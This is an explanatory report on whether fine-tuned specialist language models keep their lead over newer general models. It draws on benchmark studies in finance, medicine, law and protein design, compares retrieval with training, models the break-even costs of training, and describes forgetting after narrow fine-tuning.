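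The method is harder to apply when the output is a long document, as in most legal work. Thomson Reuters had senior lawyers spend months writing scoring rules for difficult research questions, listing every component a good answer needs. It also used lawyers fresh from commercial practice to teach the model what clients care about. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Indemnities deserve close attention in most commercial agreements but seldom matter in confidentiality agreements. A model that has learned only legal doctrine would flag them equally in both.

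Experts also disagree, and more data does not remove the disagreement. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts marked the same answers out of ten. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.49, and their marks differed by almost two points on average. A model trained on all their marks learns a mix of their judgments that none of them would defend. To address this, Thomson Reuters calibrated its lawyers on worked examples and measured their agreement throughout the project. It treated a drop in agreement as a sign that the task was badly specified.

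## Do specialised models keep up with larger general ones?

Bridgewater's lead was over general models that are already out of date. A specialised model stops improving when its training ends, while the large laboratories keep releasing better general models. The value of specialising therefore depends on how long a lead lasts, and in the two best-known cases, both from 2023, it hardly lasted.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

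Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that most of the company's uses for a language model were financial, and that a model built for finance would serve them better than a general one. They pretrained a model with 50 billion weights from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. On financial tests, it clearly beat older general models, including one with 176 billion weights.

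OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on eight financial datasets and compared its scores with BloombergGPT's published ones. They also included small models that other researchers had trained for a single task. The table shows the five datasets with a BloombergGPT score. The last row gives accuracy, and the other rows give F1 scores.

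| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and microblogs | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a chain of questions about financial figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. BloombergGPT did better only at finding names, and its knowledge of finance probably contributed little to that result, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model, scored 61.0 on the same task.

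The comparison between GPT-4 and BloombergGPT does not isolate the effect of training on financial text. Li and colleagues think GPT-4 did better partly because it was larger. GPT-4 had also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, while BloombergGPT had only been pretrained. Because Bloomberg kept its model private, Li and colleagues had to take its scores from the company's paper, so the test questions were not always the same. Still, a bank choosing a model in 2023 would have had little reason to prefer BloombergGPT.

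The content of Bloomberg's corpus helps explain why its advantage was so small. Web pages supplied 298 billion of the 363 billion financial tokens, and Bloomberg's own news and analysis only 5 billion. Other developers could collect much of the same material. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training *BloombergGPT* took 650,000 processor-hours and cost about $2.67 million, and warns that a model of a fast-moving market soon needs the same training again.

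The small models in the last column did better than BloombergGPT on every task and beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on two. They were cheap, but each did only one task, and their performance depended heavily on their training data. The name-finding model that scored 82.7 had trained on similar financial agreements, while the same kind of model scored 17.2 after training on general text.

### Med-PaLM 2 and a better prompt

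Med-PaLM 2 was Google's medical version of PaLM 2, fine-tuned partly on public medical question sets. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, which was a record when Google reported it in 2023. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt that included five solved questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights, using a method they called Medprompt.

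1. GPT-4 answers each question in the exam's training set and writes out its reasoning. A program discards every case in which the answer is wrong.
2. When a test question arrives, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them into the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

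The written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the solved examples and the shuffled options added 2.2 points each. GPT-4's own explanations worked better as examples than those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%). The team set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to guard against tuning the prompt to the test, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. GPT-4 with Medprompt won eight of the study's nine medical tests and tied one.

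The main objection is that nobody applied Medprompt to Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues took the model's scores from Google's paper. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 was five points behind Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA, so the specialised model might have stayed ahead if it had also used Medprompt. The objection is fair but weaker than it seems, because Google had also gone beyond a simple prompt. It tried several methods on each test and reported the best result, and one of them called the model 44 times per question.

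Medprompt also used the exam's training questions, the kind of material Google had used for fine-tuning. To some extent, the study therefore compares fine-tuning on these questions with putting them in the prompt. It doesn't rule out gains from doing both, and Nori and colleagues say that fine-tuning and prompting may complement each other. But they did show that a general model could get the higher score without medical fine-tuning. Medprompt raised GPT-4's scores over a bare prompt by about seven points in medicine, and by about the same amount in a group of other subjects that included law, accounting and nursing.

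According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), general models by then often surpassed models with a great deal of medical training.

### The same race among small models

Some small general models also overtake specialised ones, as large commercial models do. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* compares open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, some general and some with medical training. It uses eight existing tests, mostly exam-style, and a new one called MR-Bench, built from 1,000 real hospital admissions. In MR-Bench, the model reads a patient's diagnoses, history and allergies, then picks the missing drug or the right procedures from eight options. Many of the wrong drugs would interact badly with the right one.

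| Model | Eight existing tests (%) | MR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| MedGemma 4B, trained from it | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 28.5 |
| BioMed-R1 8B, trained from it | 61.3 | 39.7 |
| MedS³ 8B, trained from it | 58.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, no medical training | 66.0 | 43.6 |

On the existing tests, medical training raised MedGemma's average by eight points (17%) over its base model and BioMed-R1's by ten points (19%). But Qwen3, a general model, had the highest average, 14.5 points above Llama 3.1, a general model of the same size released about nine months earlier. Switching to a newer base model therefore raised the average more than the best medical training did.

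Language accounts for part of Qwen3's lead. One of the eight tests is in Chinese, and the medical models trained from Llama did badly on it. Without that test, BioMed-R1, a specialised model trained from an older base, almost catches up, averaging 64.2% to Qwen3's 65.9%. Still, a training project that only nearly matches Qwen3 is hard to justify when Qwen3 is free to download.

On the hospital cases, medical training helped or harmed depending on the base model. MedGemma scored 10 points lower than Gemma, while MedS³ scored 15 points higher than Llama. The HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe raised Llama 3.1's score from 28.5% to 37.3%, but Qwen2.5's only from 40.4% to 41.0%. Medical training seems mostly to have given weaker base models what stronger ones already had. Size mattered more than medical training or the choice of base model. GPT-5 scored 64.1% on MR-Bench, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.3%.

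*BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, led to a similar conclusion. Most medical models did worse than general ones. The researchers attribute this to outdated base models and to training text that came mainly from biomedical papers, which read very differently from patient records. Outdated bases are hard to avoid, because a better one often comes out before the project ends. Baichuan M2 likewise trailed a newer general model in Warner and colleagues' comparison.

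### Can a small German model match a larger general one?

Hospitals that keep their records in-house often have to use a small model. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether continued pretraining could make a 7-billion-parameter model competitive with a general 24-billion-parameter model in German medicine.

German medical text is scarce, so the team extracted it from a public collection of 428 million German web documents. A general model labelled about 260,000 documents as medical or not. The team then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the rest, which left 7.3 million documents totalling 5.1 billion words. They trained three models on this text for two passes, then merged each one with its original version. The table gives average scores on four German medical tests.

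| Model | Before (%) | After training and merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 74.9 |

Fine-tuning roughly halved the gap between the better of the two small models and the 24-billion-parameter model, which had no specialised training, from 12.9 points to 6.7. The small model came within about three points on anatomy and clinical knowledge but was still far behind on licensing questions, scoring 54.2% against 68.8%.

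The team also had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to the same medical question. Qwen2.5 7B won 9% of its comparisons with the larger model before training and 31% afterwards. Doll and colleagues stress that this is a 3.5-fold increase, but the small model still lost most of the time.

Training raised the largest model's exam scores by three points, but the judge preferred the original model's answers. The researchers suspect that the merging method was the cause, because they had not adjusted its settings for a model of that size. Training also had other side effects. The worst was in Mistral 7B, which mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers after training, up from 12.

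These results are fairly good evidence that continued pretraining narrows the gap between smaller and larger models without closing it, though the licensing questions were machine-translated and no doctor checked the judge's choices. Switching to a newer base model might have helped as much. On the eight tests in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Qwen3 8B scored 11 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B, while Qwen2.5 gained 6 points here from training on 5 billion words of German medical text. The tests differ, so the two gains are only roughly comparable, but it would be worth testing the newest small model without further training before repeating the German project.

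### The strongest general models beside the best specialists

In medicine, the most prominent recent comparison put general models well ahead. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and the AI assistant from UpToDate, a medical reference service. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores.

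| Test | GPT | Gemini | Claude | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing questions | above 89.6% | 97.4% | above 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Open-ended health conversations | 88.0% | 79.3% | 77.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on questions that physicians had asked in practice.

The study was controversial. Its conversations came from OpenAI's HealthBench and an OpenAI model graded the answers, so GPT's first place is weak evidence that it is the best. But Google's and Anthropic's models had no such advantage and still beat the clinical products by more than 14 points. A better objection is that the ranking changes with the test, since the medical systems came out ahead in Zhao and colleagues' Chinese benchmark. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, says there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of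 system improves patients' health.

In law the two kinds are about level, to judge by Thomson and Claude Opus 4.8.

Protein design is a more surprising case, because its specialised models are a different kind of program from language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and drug researchers want small proteins that stick to a chosen target in the body. Specialised models such as RFdiffusion learn to design them from known protein structures. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

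In the laboratory test, GPT-6.2, a general model, designed the three-dimensional shapes for five targets. Specialised models supplied amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes and helped choose which candidates to make. Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 bound to their target. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, this success rate was 10.9%, compared with 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper. The two experiments had different conditions, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

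OpenAI's computer tests were more favourable. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists several results beside those of specialised models.

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
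| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% result came from a research model that OpenAI has not released. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task. OpenAI also warns that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark material, and that they are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, which is another job for specialised models. Even so, general models have become competitive at a task that seemed to need specialised training data. In August, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets.

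A laboratory can use both kinds of model. The most useful arrangement is probably the one in OpenAI's experiment, where the general model plans and the specialised models do the steps they are good at.

### Tuning to a field or to a firm

The companies that lost their lead had tuned models to a whole profession. A *Financial Times* article of July 2026 argued that tuning to a single firm may last longer. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of the article, gives its two examples. In one, developers tuned the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 for legal work, and it matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. The other appears to be Bridgewater's model. (CMS takes the eleventh to refer to the cost of training, although Bridgewater's comparable figure was for the cost per task.)

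A general model improves by learning from more public text, more generated text and harder exercises. Any of these can teach it more law, but not what one fund's investors consider worth reading. The next general model should therefore catch up with a legal model but stay behind the fund's model.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Bridgewater's lead was measured only once, and showing that it lasts would require repeating the same test with the general models of a year later. The lead could also shrink, because much of the improvement came from the experts' written instructions. A better general model may follow those more closely and so gain on the tuned model without seeing any private data. The legal example is weaker still, because it is the field-wide kind that the article expects to become outdated quickly.

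Even so, Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) in August that many companies were fine-tuning open models on particular datasets to build industry-specific models.

Small models also do well on narrow tasks. Rosenblat (2026), in *When Smaller Models Win*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, mentions a model with 4 billion weights that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search tests, and another that beat the GPT-5 models in a few kinds of negotiation, such as over salary. This resembles Li and colleagues' results, where single-task models stayed competitive with GPT-4 longest. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and stronger models were available by the time the article appeared.

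It may be more useful for a firm to ask which part of its work it can keep when it changes models. Labelled decisions can train whichever open-weight model is best at the time, whereas the weights Bloomberg got from training BloombergGPT could not be moved into GPT-4. Developers of legal models already work this way. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by mid-August the legal AI company Harvey had announced a model built partly on it, according to Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026).

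CMS notes that this plan relies on labels from employees, who may not want to hand over decades of expertise to a system that could replace them.

### When does the training pay for itself?

The simplest calculation divides the cost of training by the saving on each query:

break-even number of queries = training cost ÷ (cost per query of the general model − cost per query of the specialised model).

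The numbers in this example are invented. An insurer wants to sort 500,000 incoming documents a month. Its underwriters spend $200,000 worth of time labelling examples, and engineers and computing cost another $100,000. A frontier model would cost 4 cents a document, while the tuned open-weight model costs 1 cent, including the machines it runs on. The saving is 3 cents a document, so the project breaks even after $300,000 ÷ $0.03 = 10 million documents, or 20 months.

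Accuracy can matter more than price. If the tuned model makes five fewer mistakes per hundred documents, and each mistake costs a dollar to fix, it saves another 5 cents a document. The break-even point then falls to 3.75 million documents, or seven and a half months.

Both calculations assume that nothing else changes. If new general models halve the price of the same work every six months, the saving per document drops from 3 cents to 1 cent after six months and to nothing after a year.

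| Invented case | Result |
|---|---|
| Tuned model is cheaper; general models do not change | Breaks even after 20 months |
| Tuned model is cheaper; general price halves every six months | Never breaks even (recovers $120,000 of $300,000) |
| Tuned model is cheaper and more accurate; general models do not change | Breaks even after 7.5 months |
| Same, but general price halves every six months, and the first new model matches the tuned one's accuracy | Never breaks even (recovers $270,000) |
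| Same price falls, but the accuracy lead lasts | Breaks even after 8 months |

The last two rows express the *Financial Times* argument in figures. The project has to pay for itself almost at once if the next general model will match the tuned one's accuracy, but falling prices hardly matter if the firm's own judgement provides a lasting lead.

Six months is a reasonable guess at the interval. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) still named GPT-5.6 among the leading models in July, and by November OpenAI was reporting results for GPT-6.2.

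The price comparison above also overstates the savings from training. The tuned model is cheap mainly because it starts from an open-weight model, which the insurer could run untrained for the same money. Real price differences are large. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) in July that he could choose between paying a handful of cents per million output tokens for a Chinese model and 30 to 50 dollars for others. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that for many routine tasks the cheaper models were good enough and could cost up to 50 times less. If the untrained open model is good enough, training doesn't reduce running costs, so only better accuracy can justify its cost. If the tuned model makes five fewer mistakes per hundred than the untrained one, the invented project breaks even after 6 million documents, or a year.

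Later rounds cost less because the insurer already has its labels. Moving to a new base model costs only the $100,000 for engineers and computing, which the insurer recovers in four months with the same accuracy lead. With new models arriving every six months, the insurer could just about afford to keep up.

Document volume decides most cases, however. A smaller insurer with 20,000 documents a month would need more than 15 years to recover the original $300,000, even if it saved the full 8 cents per document and no new general models came out.

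## Is it better to give the model the documents when it answers?

A small insurer that cannot recover the cost of training can still use retrieval to give a general model its files. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default when a company wants answers about documents that the model's developer did not train on. Training is worth its cost to such a firm only if it adds something the documents do not.

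### How retrieval works

Suppose a fitter asks how tight the housing bolts should be on a K40 pump from 2016, and the company has the made-up manual from the earlier example.

1. **Split.** A program cuts the manual into chunks. Yang and colleagues used chunks of 1,000 tokens, each sharing 300 with its neighbour. Without an overlap, a cut could separate the normal torque from the exception for old pumps.
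2. **Index.** An embedding model, which makes the vectors, processes every chunk in advance.
3. **Search.** The program ranks the chunks by the inner product q · d, where q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. Many systems also match keywords, which helps with part numbers.
4. **Insert.** The program puts the best few chunks into the prompt with the question.
5. **Answer.** The model writes its answer from the chunks, ideally citing them.

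### Where retrieval fails

If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will probably quote it. In medicine, the search often does. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 experts checked each step for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained information needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used them in its answer.

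Bad passages can also keep the model from using what it already knows. When the search missed the evidence for an essential point, Llama covered the point 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without search. The share of GPT-4o's answers rated factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% with retrieval.

Questions that need several documents are harder still. To list every pump with a torque below 40 newton-metres, the model needs the right page for each pump, and four chunks may cover only four pumps. If the search finds each necessary passage 80% of the time, independently, it finds all of four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes newer systems that search repeatedly, using what they have read to choose the next query. But a search based on a wrong guess can miss the evidence. In one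 child's case in Kim and colleagues' study, the model's first guess was a parvovirus infection, so it searched for that and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

A model may fail to use the right text even when it is in the prompt. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models the relevant document directly, with no search step. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models could not have learned in pretraining, such as the laws of a fictional country, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. Models solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the document. With it, ten frontier models averaged 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had the manual for a drone delivery system and correctly refused to call a function that did not exist, but it left out the airspace request that the manual required.

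These results look worse than they are because an answer must meet every criterion on its list, and the lists average 16.6 criteria. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would solve only about 17% of the tasks. Still, an answer that meets 90% of the criteria may be no use to a drone operator. Better search is unlikely to help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the supplied text, yet twelve methods for finding, reorganising or checking that text gave only limited gains.

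### Retrieval against training on new events

Two studies compared retrieval with training on events too recent for the models to have seen. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) uses 910 multiple-choice questions about American events from August to November 2023. The researchers tried continued pretraining on Wikipedia articles about those events, both as written and with ten paraphrases of each chunk. Yang and colleagues used questions that combine several facts about 2024 events, and added supervised fine-tuning on questions about the same events. All the models have about 7 billion weights, and guessing would score 25%.

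| Events and model | No help | Continued pretraining | Fine-tuning on questions | Retrieval | Continued pretraining and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Mistral | 48.1% | 58.8% | not tested | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| 2023, Llama 2 | 35.3% | 39.2% | not tested | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| 2023, Orca 2 | 45.6% | 56.6% | not tested | 87.6% | 82.6% |
| 2024, Mistral | 27.6% | 32.0% | 81.3% | 65.4% | not tested |
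| 2024, Llama 2 | 27.8% | 32.9% | 83.2% | 67.2% | not tested |
| 2024, Llama 2 Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 88.4% | 75.3% | not tested |

(The 2023 figures for continued pretraining are for the version with paraphrases.)

Retrieval beat continued pretraining by a wide margin every time. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, continued pretraining also lowered accuracy with retrieval by about five to seven points. Training on the articles as written reduced Llama 2's accuracy to 21.9%, which is worse than guessing. Adding paraphrases raised accuracy steadily, which fits later work on synthetic rewriting.

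Both studies used weak forms of continued pretraining by current standards. Yang and colleagues used unmodified text to train a small LoRA add-on, and their general setup cut training sequences at 300 tokens, so the model may have missed most of each 1,000-token chunk. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model of the same size on a far larger volume of rewritten text, and it matched a model that was given the passages.

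Fine-tuning on questions appears to beat retrieval in Yang and colleagues' results, but the test favoured fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same 200-token passages, so the two sets must often have covered the same facts. The fine-tuned models also had a special output layer that could only choose among the answer options. The scores show that a model can learn a set of events well if it trains on questions about nearly all of them, but they provide little evidence about events that the questions leave out.

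Ovadia and colleagues also tested five subjects already covered in the models' pretraining data, including anatomy and astronomy. Retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons, usually by a few points. These figures slightly overstate retrieval's advantage because they use the best result from several settings for the number of retrieved chunks. With Mistral on anatomy, accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on that number, and no setting was best in every case.

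Retrieval can help even with subjects a model has already studied. To test why, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and then let them search either new text or their own pretraining text. For the larger models, searching text they had already seen gave 72–92% of the benefit of searching new text. The study measured benefit by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so these percentages don't translate directly into accuracy. The result still suggests that retrieval helps with facts a model has stored but can't recall, which Calderon and colleagues call "lost keys", as well as with facts it never stored, which they call "empty shelves".

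Retrieval is not always better. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on 1,273 American medical licensing questions.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 points, while neither change from retrieval was statistically significant. The passages came from explanations written for a different exam, and licensing questions mostly require combining findings, so a textbook paragraph may not help much. Buskila also suggests that such a small model struggles to read three passages and solve the problem at once. The experiment is good evidence against adding a loosely related library to a small model, but it doesn't show how the model would do with a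 document that contains the answer.

### What medical training adds once the evidence is in the prompt

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave models exactly the right documents and asked them to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses in 24 medical specialties. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies on one question. Three models, one of which (o4-mini) also took the test, scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

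In the memory condition, the model had only the title of the meta-analysis. It broke the title into smaller questions and answered them before drafting a conclusion. In the ideal condition, it received the abstracts of all the studies that the meta-analysis covered, typically 11. In an intermediate condition, it searched 25,000 abstracts, of which 2,250 belonged to the 81 meta-analyses and the rest were random. In the last condition, it received the right abstracts with every factual claim reversed.

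| Model | From memory | Search, five abstracts per query | All the right abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 | 3.03 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.68 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.37 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.27 | 2.53 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

Without documents, MedGemma scored 0.403 points higher than plain Gemma, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). When both models were given the right abstracts, the difference shrank to 0.140 and was no longer significant (p = 0.054). The abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.807, twice as much as the medical training did.

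The medical advantage probably shrank without disappearing, since the p-value of 0.054 only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. People with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology and health science also scored 20 of the meta-analyses. Their scores gave a lead of 0.433 from memory and 0.150 with the abstracts, close to the automatic scores, but neither lead was significant with so few cases. Ha and colleagues did not test whether the shrinkage was significant. They also kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions Gemini 2.5 Flash judged could be inferred from the abstracts, which favoured giving the model the documents.

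With an ordinary search that returned five abstracts per query, MedGemma still led by 0.31 points, so medical training may matter more when the search is imperfect. Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of MedGemma's size, slightly outperformed MedGemma when answering from memory and matched it when given the right abstracts.

Medical training probably improved MedGemma's recall of medical facts, many of which the abstracts also supplied. When a search can find a document that states the missing fact, fine-tuning fills a part of the gap that retrieval would fill anyway. The rest of the gap is in weighing the evidence, and medical training did not clearly help with this. Even the best model averaged only 3.17 out of 5 with documents.

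Every model wrote a false conclusion based on the reversed evidence and scored well below its result from memory. This is alarming in medicine, but the ideal behaviour is hard to define. A model given a manufacturer's manual should use the manual's torque value even when it contradicts the model's training, and Dou and colleagues' tasks require this. The model would need some way to judge which sources are reliable, and neither test measures that.

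### When training still pays

Training can teach a model to use documents better, whatever their subject. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team took 3,515 public documents and changed the names and figures, renumbered the sections and shuffled the lists, so that a model could not rely on memory. Another model wrote questions about each document and criteria for a good answer. The team kept a question only if a strong model met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, with a gap of at least 40 percentage points.

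The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on 9,625 such examples, which raised its score on *CL-bench* from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 24.6%, about the same as a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights (23.9%). The model had learned to read better, but its recall of obscure facts did not improve (20.9% before, 20.4% after). Some of the gain may come from practice for this particular test, because the training documents followed the benchmark's list of subjects and the reward used its grading prompt. Scores on a companion test also rose, from 8.4% to 13.8%. The model still fails about three quarters of the *CL-bench* tasks, as do newer and much larger models.

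Training can also improve the search. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages, and had the model reason about each question before searching. On five medical tests, this method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 6.6 points over answering without documents, while ordinary retrieval raised it by 2.1. The method also beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, including MedGemma 27B, which behaved much like general models of similar accuracy. But the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 27B, still did best without documents. They probably knew most of what was in the library, and the tests didn't cover private protocols or very recent guidelines, where retrieval should matter most.

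A team can fine-tune the embedding model, the answering model or both. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compares training them separately, together and in two phases. The three methods improved results about equally but needed different amounts of computing, so a team can reasonably choose the one that needs the least computing among those its data allows. Thomson Reuters took a similar approach when it trained Thomson to search and cite. However, the base model without this training was slightly more factual when both models had equal access to the company's library.

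Retrieval can't supply judgement that nobody has written down. Bridgewater's model had each document in its prompt but still needed the investors' labels to sort the documents well. Dou and colleagues found a related pattern in law, where models did much better at applying written rules from the prompt than at advising on a case, which takes professional judgement. The difference exceeded 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. An underwriter's firm could put its whole rulebook into the prompt, and the model would still lack the part of her skill that the rulebook omits.

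Cost per query favours training only in some cases, such as when each answer needs a very long document. Retrieving four chunks of 1,000 tokens adds 4,000 tokens to every prompt. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that is 0.4 cents a question, or $2,000 a month for 500,000 questions, which would rarely justify a training project. If every answer needed a 200,000-token rulebook, the same number of questions would cost $100,000 a month before any discount for repeated text, and training would be much easier to justify.

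The same arithmetic applies when a whole body of knowledge bears on each answer. Twenty years of an insurer's claims may show which kinds of building flood, but no four passages would show the pattern, and the full record would not fit in a prompt. Models also perform worse when prompts are long. In Dou and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The ten models averaged only 11.8% on tasks where they had to infer a rule from data or work inside a simulation. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a middle way that passes private knowledge to the model in a compact internal form of fixed size, without changing its weights, searching for documents or using a long prompt.

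Training on the claims might teach the model the pattern directly, but none of these comparisons included such a task. Hou and colleagues' best-trained model answered fewer than a third of the questions that required it to combine facts it had learned, which is a reason for caution. For a pattern like this, an ordinary statistical model fitted to the claims may work better for the insurer than either method.

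## What does a model lose when it is specialised?

Further training, unlike retrieval, changes a model's weights. The model also uses those weights for everything else, so it can lose some of its general ability and some of the safe behaviour that its developer trained into it. Testing the model only on the new field does not show either loss.

### Why one field wears away the others

A model does not store what it learns from pump manuals in a separate set of weights. At each training step, the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the current text, regardless of the effect on other text. This does little lasting harm in pretraining because the text is so mixed. If one step makes the model's French slightly worse, a later page of French pushes the weights back. When training switches to a single field, the corrections from other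 kinds of text stop.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the damage with a formula:

rise in loss on general text ≈ ½ × Δθᵀ H Δθ.

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and H, the curvature, measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. There is no term in Δθ alone because pretraining ends near a minimum, where the loss is almost flat. Doubling a change in the same direction quadruples the damage. The early steps therefore do little harm, and the damage can be large before anybody checks for it.

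The direction in which the weights move also matters, probably more than the distance. *MIXSD* (2026), a study of how to add facts without forgetting, compared about 40 checkpoints at each of three model sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The distance the weights moved hardly predicted the loss of general ability (correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10). A measure of the curvature along the direction they moved in predicted it better (0.56, 0.82 and 0.57).

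*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *SPA*, shows a hidden loss most clearly. It fine-tuned models on narrow tasks and ran 15 general tests before and after. Twelve of the tests are multiple choice, and the other three require the model to write solutions to competition mathematics problems (MATH) or short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). These are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent.

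| Model | Picking an answer (average of 12) | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.8 | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Tuned to sort contract clauses | 61.3 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| Tuned to sort voice commands | 57.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Tuned to answer questions on a passage | 66.9 | 33.4 | 51.8 | 58.8 |

A legal team that tested only clause sorting would have missed these losses, and one that also ran a few multiple-choice exams would have seen a small drop. The models tuned on sorting tasks had apparently learned to reply with only a label, which fails when the task is to write a program. The model tuned on passages, which was trained in a broader skill, lost much less.

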